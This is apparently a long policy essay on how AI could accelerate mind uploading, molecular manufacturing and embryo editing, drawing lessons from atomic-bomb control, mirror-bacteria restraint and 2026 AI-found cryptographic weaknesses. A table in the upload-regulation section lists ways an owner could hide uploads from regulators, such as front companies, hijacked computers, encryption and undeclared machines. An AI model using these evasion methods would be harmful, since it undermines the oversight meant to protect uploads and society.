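Limits on copying uploads would preserve equal votes. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably restrict births. For uploads, a government could set a quota or require anyone who makes a copy to deposit enough money to support it. Such limits would also protect a basic income, because a fixed fund shared among ten times as many people would give each a tenth as much.

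Limiting the number of copies and giving each lawful copy a full vote would treat uploads most fairly. But this would be hard to sustain if only one country did it, because a neighbour that didn't limit copying could soon have a much larger economy. Dividing one person's vote among their copies is less fair but needs much less international agreement.

### What a regulator could see

| Sign | What it would suggest | How an owner could avoid notice |
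|---|---|---|
| Brain-scanning equipment | Someone is making new uploads | Copy an existing file |
| Large purchases of chips | Someone could run many uploads | Use front companies or hijacked computers |
| Electricity use and waste heat | A large computer is running | Run few uploads, or run them slowly |
| Programs on an inspected computer | An upload is present | Encrypt it, or move it to an undeclared computer |

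An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the 10,000 to 40,000 chips needed for an early upload would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 to 22,000 American homes. That is too much to hide in a cellar, but an owner might hide an upload in a large data centre, because electricity use does not reveal whether chips are running an upload or an ordinary program such as a weather forecast.

Uploads would become much harder to detect as the computing they needed fell. If it fell by a factor of 10,000, an upload could run on one to four chips. Its owner could cut its power use a further thousandfold by running it at a thousandth of human speed. A paused copy would use almost no power, and sending one abroad would require only an internet connection.

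Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors who could examine everything on a private computer, report any crime and then discard their memories. Owners could check the inspector's published code to confirm that it would not reveal legitimate secrets. This could make searches much less intrusive, but inspectors could search only the computers that the regulator knew about. Governments would therefore need a register of powerful chips, which would be easiest to start while running an upload still took thousands of chips.

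Rules about voting would be easier to enforce than rules about cruelty. A copy has to come forward to vote, and officials can then ask when it was made and by whom. But a copy held captive may never have contact with anyone except its owner, so cruelty to it could go unnoticed.

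## How fast AI could bring these technologies

Visscher and colleagues thought scientists might be able to edit tens or hundreds of genetic variants in an embryo in about thirty years. That forecast depends on how much research people do each year. If AI did ten times as much research each year, thirty years of work might take three, but only if none of it had to wait for laboratory experiments, for results in patients or for children to grow up.

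### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate how much AI could speed up research. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to match it. In early 2025, the computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally able models each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year, so once AI did as much research as people, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

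Progress would rise less than effort. People make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Researchers also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles what they find. Economists often write this as

g = θ × R^λ / A^β

where g is the rate at which technology improves, R is research effort, A is the level technology has already reached and θ is a constant. A positive β means that discoveries get harder, and a λ below 1 means that researchers get in one another's way. Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take at least a 600-fold rise in effort, which means nearly doubling it every year.

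A simple case shows why a tenfold rise would fall far short. Suppose researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and progress has stayed steady only because effort has grown by 4% a year. If effort now rises smoothly over ten years, the decade produces the following amounts of progress.

| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 24 |
| 100-fold | 57 |
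| 600-fold | 91 |
| 10,000-fold | 152 |
| 10 million-fold | 310 |

The last row matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. They assume that companies can no longer increase the computing power used to train each new model, and that AI does not start a self-sustaining cycle of improving its own software. Chips and efficiency still improve, but more slowly than today. AI research effort would then grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and they too estimate that this would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

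They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. But they assume that more thinking can replace experiments. Sometimes it can, but finding out what a drug does to people over five years takes five years, however many researchers work on it.

### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations,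 later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

If people had also thought, argued and voted ten times faster, history would have taken the same course in less time. But AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

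Many institutions also follow fixed schedules. If technology advanced at ten times the usual speed, forty years' worth of change would happen in a four-year presidential term. The US Congress renews its block on trials of edited embryos once a year, so each renewal would have to cover ten years' worth of research. The ten-year pause on embryo editing that Smith and Hunt proposed would have to cover a century's worth. AI advisers could help officials keep up, but voters and legislators would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

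### Experiments and adoption take time

In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days. American regulators authorised it that December, after the company had manufactured it and tested it on tens of thousands of people. An AI that designed the same vaccine in one second would have shortened those eleven months by about two days.

Even a finished invention may spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products. American factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged their buildings to suit the motors, some forty years after the first power stations. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan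 and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades, because organizations and regulators can change only slowly.

Their essay is about the spread of AI itself, but its argument also applies to things that AI invents. A hospital that wants to offer a new gene therapy must convince the regulator that the therapy is safe, whether a person or an AI designed it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century of progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. They also think that researchers with almost unlimited AI labour would learn far more from each experiment. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the best experiments, reanalyse old data, and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Robots could later do the remaining laboratory work.

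The point about averages is sound, but it doesn't help predict when any particular invention will arrive. If most of the century's worth of progress came in mathematics and computing, the decade could end without anyone having uploaded a mind. For these three technologies, the argument depends on whether AI can make experiments much more productive.

The claim that AI will spread like electricity is also weak because AI may break with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with what came before. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a reason to expect a break. He predicts that by December 2028 AI systems will be able to design their own successors, which electricity could not do. Clark's company sells AI, and his date is a guess, but this ability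 would still set AI apart from electricity if it arrived several years later.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The research organization METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

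In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months to suggest that AI might manage month-long tasks within three to six years. At the newer rate, models would manage tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, by September 2027, two and a half years after that estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The estimated time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

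Work inside companies is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its test scores, this gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the delay may be longer.

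AI models were also weaker at the judgement that research requires. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Building a molecular factory requires the same kind of judgement. Developers have to choose whether to begin with proteins or silicon, for example, and may not learn for years whether they chose correctly.

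AI has made rapid progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. By early September 2026 it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in discrete geometry, but adds that academic scientists who try AI in their own work often feel a disconnect between such feats and their own experience. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (Von Hippel, 2026) describes a smaller example from theoretical physics. Von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a particle-physics calculation that he chose because it seemed to require so much computing, and Anthropic's model Claude did it within about a month.

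These results support MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI can match and surpass the best human researchers in some fields. They provide much less evidence about fields where checking an idea requires building something. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

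AI research itself falls in between, because its experiments are computer programs but can be expensive to run. METR examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

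Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the result as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. A doubling is also far short of the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, even though AI research, unlike much of biology, does not have to wait for cells to grow.

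### The queue outside the laboratory

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

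The survey may include too many frequent AI users, because the team recruited through online panels. A longer backlog is also not necessarily bad, because a laboratory that tests as many ideas as before but picks them from a longer and better list should discover more. Still, the answers show that testing has not kept up with new ideas. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

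Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how much physical work limits the speed-up from AI. Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so if everything else became instant, a project would finish about 2.5 times as fast. The company's economic model gives a somewhat larger gain, presumably because laboratories could spend the money they saved on more experiments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the main results.

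| Field | Gain with AI as it was in late 2026 | Gain if AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.4 times | 3 to 4 times |

A company that sells AI made these calculations, which assume that scientists everywhere adopt AI. They also leave out much of the cost of equipment and any improvement in the quality of hypotheses. Still, they suggest that computational fields could speed up more than tenfold, while laboratory sciences could make thirty or forty years of progress in a decade.

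Better hypotheses could raise the laboratory figure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* described a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets. At least one design worked for 14 of the targets, and 22% to 35% of all the designs worked. At those rates, a chemist would need to test only three to five designs, on average, to find one that worked. This is what MacAskill and Moorhouse meant by better-chosen experiments. But biologists had already collected vast amounts of data on natural proteins, which helped them train models for this work, and nobody has comparable data on tools for placing carbon atoms.

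### Molecular factories

AI could take over much of the work that now slows CBN down. It could propose new tool molecules, simulate them and run many microscopes day and night without waiting for an operator to study each image. Chemists would still have to make and test the molecules. Calculated bond strengths did not predict CBN's success rate, so current simulations could not have replaced testing.

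Building a factory also requires several generations of machines, each of which has to build the next. Suppose there were ten generations, and each took three years to design and one year to build and test. Instant design would cut the total from forty years to ten. Trying many designs at once might help a team avoid dead ends, but the team still could not start building the fifth generation until the fourth worked.

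Drexler thought in 2014 that a well-funded programme might develop molecular manufacturing within ten years. If he was right, the three- or fourfold speedup in laboratory science would cut that to about three years. He was optimistic about his own idea, so it would probably take longer, but even ten years would be short compared with the decades governments have usually taken to agree on controls for new weapons.

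Progress would be much faster once a factory could copy itself. By the earlier calculation, a one-kilogram factory connected to a large power station could grow to 36 tonnes in about fifteen hours. A government that owned it would not have to persuade customers, hospitals or regulators to adopt its products. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption therefore applies much better to new medicines from such a factory than to weapons.

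### Uploads

AI is already reducing the analysis people must do to map a brain, but even if software did all the proofreading, technicians would still have to slice and photograph the tissue. Imaging a human brain in one year instead of ten would take about 300,000 electron microscopes. An ordinary economy would not build that many for this purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories that make more robots, with output doubling every few years or even months. An economy like that could supply the microscopes.

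Recording living brains is harder to speed up. A laboratory with enough microscopes can film thousands of worms at once, but a memory that takes a mouse a month to form still takes a month to study. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, a little over twenty years away. If research moved three or four times faster than it does now, that wait would shrink to six or seven years, counted from the time when AI could do all the non-physical work. However, Schons already allows for some help from AI, so his estimate may already include part of this speedup.

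The first good upload would be a file, so its owner could send copies around the world within hours. The supply of chips would limit how many could run, perhaps to only hundreds at first. But a technology explosion would probably make computing much cheaper before uploads arrived, and copies of one person could then make up a large part of the workforce within months.

Uploading for everyone would come much later, because each person would need a separate scan. Schons expects uploading to cost tens of billions of dollars, and that price would have to fall about a millionfold before ordinary people could afford it.

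### Children and adults

Suppose that in January 2030 AI made embryo editing safe and polygenic scores as accurate as possible. The first children would be born that autumn and would turn twenty in 2050. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, those twenty years would bring two centuries of progress at the old rate. Even if every child born after 2030 were enhanced, most people alive in 2050 would not be. Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory would not shorten the wait, because the resulting children would grow up no faster.

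Genetic enhancement could be invented fairly quickly. Researchers could use AI to learn more from existing genetic databases, and could observe an edited embryo's first days of development within a week. Effects in old age would still take a lifetime to appear, but a company that ignored long-term safety could start pregnancies soon after the editing became reliable.

Treatments for adults could bring benefits sooner than genetic changes to embryos, because no one would have to wait for children to grow up. A drug that improved memory could change how people worked within weeks of approval, and researchers could measure that benefit in a trial lasting months. Scientists would probably have to discover such a drug separately from their work on embryos, though, because many of the genetic variants linked to intelligence seem to act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an adult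 might do little.

Covid vaccines also show that, in an emergency, a medical product can spread in much less time than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe. More than half the world's people had received at least one dose within about a year of the first authorisations. Governments paid for the doses in advance and regulators gave them priority, and they might do the same for a drug that they believed would decide which country led the world economy.

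### Sudden invention and sudden deployment

An invention is sudden if it works soon after experts thought it was far away. Its deployment is sudden if many people feel the effects soon after it first works. AI could cause sudden invention without sudden deployment, or the reverse.

| Technology | What would slow the invention | What would slow deployment | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular factories | Building each generation of tools | Electricity | Years of laboratory work, then deployment in days or weeks |
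| Copies of a few uploads | Scans, and recordings of living brains | Chips | Years of laboratory work, then deployment in months |
| Uploading for the public | The same | A separate scan for each person | Gradual |
| Selected or edited children | Safety tests | Pregnancy and childhood | Invention possibly quick, large effects after about two decades |
| Treatments for adults | Discovery and human trials | Approval and manufacture | Invention in years, deployment possibly within one |

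These estimates assume that AI does nearly all the thinking while people or robots still do the experiments. If simulations became good enough to replace most experiments, the whole development of both molecular factories and mind uploading could happen suddenly. AI's record in mathematics makes that harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but mathematical problems can be stated completely, whereas nobody yet knows everything a simulated neuron has to include.

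Secrecy could also make a gradual invention look sudden. CBN and the brain-mapping teams publish their results, so outsiders can roughly follow their progress. A government or company that expected a decisive advantage would have good reason to stop publishing as it got close, and its rivals might not learn that it had built a molecular factory until they saw the factory's products.

A country that failed to anticipate embryo editing would still have years to regulate clinics while the first few thousand edited children were young. But nearly all the time to respond to a self-copying factory or a loyal upload would come before the technology worked, when many people still doubted that it ever would.

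## Three attempts at control: the atomic bomb, mirror bacteria and encryption

Governments and scientists have faced this problem of timing before. They tried to control the atomic bomb after it had destroyed two cities, and they tried to control mirror bacteria when the ability to make them was at least ten years away. When AI systems found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, companies and officials had a few months to decide what to reveal and whether to keep looking.

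### A bomb built in secret

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after he became president and less than four months before Hiroshima. Joseph Stalin, who had spies at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, had known about the project for years.

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was ready. He thought an agreement would be much harder to reach once one ally had the weapon and the other felt threatened by it. Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the secret and to have someone make sure Bohr wasn't leaking it.

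Serious American planning for international control began only in January 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the problem to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, supplied many of the ideas. The department released their work, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

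The consultants first considered letting countries build what they liked and sending inspectors to check that nobody made bombs. They rejected this because peaceful and military nuclear programs share most of the same steps. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium, the other bomb fuel. Inspectors would have had to guess what the owners of each plant intended.

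They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would see it happen, and the consultants expected other countries to have time to respond before that government had bombs.

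### Why the Soviet Union refused

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier chosen by Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added that violators must always be punished, and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss checks on compliance.

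Under the American sequence, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while the United States kept the world's only atomic bombs. A UN majority friendly to Washington could also have voted to punish the Soviet Union, which would have had no veto. Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether Stalin was building a bomb. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme to build one two weeks after Hiroshima.

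At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. Baruch's additions made refusal easier, but Stalin would probably have rejected the original version too, because he wanted a bomb and no inspectors. Bohr's approach might have failed for the same reason, though it would not have required Stalin to trust a country that already had the bomb.

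The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than two months earlier, American intelligence had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

### Controlling the fuel

The Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design, and spying probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. But spies couldn't supply the fuel, and the Soviet Union was so short of uranium that its scientists started their first reactors with material seized in Germany.

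Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being and committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to build nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

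Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but violated the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a large enrichment programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, because American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want one.

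Bomb fuel is hard to make, which gives inspectors a great advantage. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The different forms are chemically almost identical, so a country has to separate them by a tiny difference in weight. By the standard enrichment formula, making enough fuel for one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 5,000 simple centrifuges running for a year. A government can hide such a plant for a while, but the plant needs special materials, many engineers and foreign suppliers whom other governments can watch.

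Knowledge was much harder to contain. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts but never got a working enrichment plant, and gave up in 2003.

The treaty left enrichment in national hands, which Lilienthal's group had warned against. Enriching uranium to 4%, an ordinary level for a power station, takes about three quarters of the work needed to make bomb fuel. Iran enriched uranium for years while insisting that its aims were peaceful, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its plants. Even so, control of the fuel has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, while the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four. A rule is much more likely to keep working after a secret gets out if it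 governs something that is still hard to make once everyone knows how.

### Bacteria that nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Chemists have made mirror proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

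In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune cells recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. For a full immune response, the body also has to cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces, but the enzymes that cut them hardly work on mirror proteins. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body without provoking much of an immune response.

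The danger would extend beyond people, because animals and plants rely on similar defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. If mirror bacteria could live in soil or seawater, people might never get rid of them.

All this is inference, since no mirror bacteria exist to test. The evidence comes from experiments on mirror proteins, which provoke weak antibody responses in animals, and from people with inherited immune defects, who can die of infections that others hardly notice. One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The 38 scientists replied that some common nutrients have no handedness. They could not show that a mirror bacterium would thrive, but argued that the possible harm was too great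 and too permanent to justify making one to find out.

Several of them had once wanted to make such cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and the article's lead author, had worked towards one with money from the US National Science Foundation, but stopped after studying the risks. The group asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

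Other bodies have largely agreed. In February 2025, scientists meeting in Asilomar, California, called on researchers not to create mirror life. Biologists had discussed limits on recombinant DNA at Asilomar fifty years earlier. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris discussed mirror life in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. These are recommendations, and a laboratory that ignored them would not break any treaty.

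People have given up little so far by not making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make small ones without a living mirror cell. No company sold mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for them. An army would have little use for a weapon that might kill its own country's people and crops. Mirror bacteria are hardly double-edged in the narrow sense used earlier, because people can have most of the benefit without the dangerous organism.

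Agreement has been weaker where researchers would have to give up more. Large mirror proteins are hard to make. Tools for making them cheaply might help drug developers but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Scientists at a conference in Manchester in September 2025 disagreed about how far such work should go. The restraint is also untested, since nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by now anyway. This case shows that scientists will give up a distant and dangerous goal when they can get most of what they wanted another way. Parents who want a healthier child, or patients who hope to outlive their bodies, may have no such alternative.

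### Two sets of findings about encryption

When someone logs in to a bank, their computer and the bank's have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. This works because some calculations are easy to perform but extremely hard to undo. To break the RSA system, for example, an eavesdropper would have to split a huge number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both. Nobody has built one large enough, but cryptographers have developed replacements for both systems, known as post-quantum cryptography.

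By mid-2026 AI had become good at finding weaknesses in such systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Two further sets of findings became public within three days of each other, and many people confused them.

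| | Anthropic's lattice results | The unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet |
| Published details | Full papers | None, not even the names of the systems |
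| Official or expert view of the danger | Far from a practical attack | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in so many dimensions, and cryptographers use problems like this to hide keys. NIST, the US standards agency, based some of its new standards on "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster. The patterns might also help an attacker, and Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits them.

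The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each repeating block, while that of an exponential attack grows as 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the first figure from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ and the second from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². This is a large theoretical advance, but the constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, would fall far short of breaking the weakest settings of the two standards it examined. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the attack's advantage at large n matters less.

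Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the group two weeks before publication. The group found that some of the results strengthened the case for lattices without such patterns. It expected the attack to improve, but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems because a quantum computer could break the old ones far more easily. It also advised users to choose the strongest settings they could and to make their systems easy to change. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results did not break lattice cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards.

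The unpublished findings are more worrying for anyone using the internet now. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US agencies revealed on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

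Outsiders had to guess which systems were weak. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other clues pointing to a widely used elliptic curve, but none confirms it. He argues that secrecy causes panic and could lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade. Naming the weak system would help its users decide what to replace first but also show attackers where to look.

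### Whether to stop looking

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had been warning the government privately since the summer. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared China might steal the work.

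Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said the agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had stopped. On 8 December, Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

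In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had "always existed" and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

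They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but most academic cryptographers would accept her point about testing.

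The argument is strongest for the new standards, because defenders need to know about any serious flaw before the whole world depends on them. It is weaker for systems that everyone already has to replace. Another attack on those might show which to replace first, but a thief could also steal it. Pausing work on attacks against the old systems while continuing to test the new ones would therefore make more sense than a general halt. The sources who spoke to Reuters described something closer to a general halt, with leading American companies at a virtual standstill.

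A pause by American companies can also work only for a limited time. By early December, Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, one source said, and some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, foreign researchers could soon find the same weaknesses without stealing anything. According to Geo News, the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Researchers need many chips to make such discoveries with AI, so a government has more to control now than it did then. But anyone who knows the method can send it anywhere in a short file.

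### Replacements that were already waiting

Defenders could respond quickly mainly because they had prepared for a different threat, large quantum computers. NIST opened a public competition for post-quantum systems in 2016, when such computers were a distant prospect, and released the first three finished standards in 2024 (NIST, 2024). In October 2026, two months before the warning, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the agency's plan for retiring the old systems. Operators of US national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials therefore only had to tell people to carry out an existing plan sooner. If the warning had come in 2015, they would have had no finished standard to recommend.

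The two companies that discovered the weaknesses also had good reasons to cooperate. Their own secrets depended on the weak systems, and they gained more from a repair than from an attack. A criminal group or a hostile government that found the same weaknesses first would have kept them secret. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that eight large technology firms backed the government's call on the day it came. These firms run much of the world's web traffic, phones and cloud computing, and can change encryption on many devices with a software update.

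Cryptographers spent those years building a defence against quantum computers, and the same defence now protects against AI's discoveries. Preparing a defence early can therefore help even if people misjudge the source of an attack, as long as they predict its target. Nobody has comparable standards ready for hostile molecular factories or stolen uploads.

Although the warning came quickly, banks, hospitals and power companies will need years to replace old equipment, some of which cannot be updated. New encryption also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If the unpublished weaknesses expose the keys to those messages, anyone who rediscovers the weaknesses will be able to read years of old secrets, however quickly the owners change their systems.

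## What the cases share and where they differ

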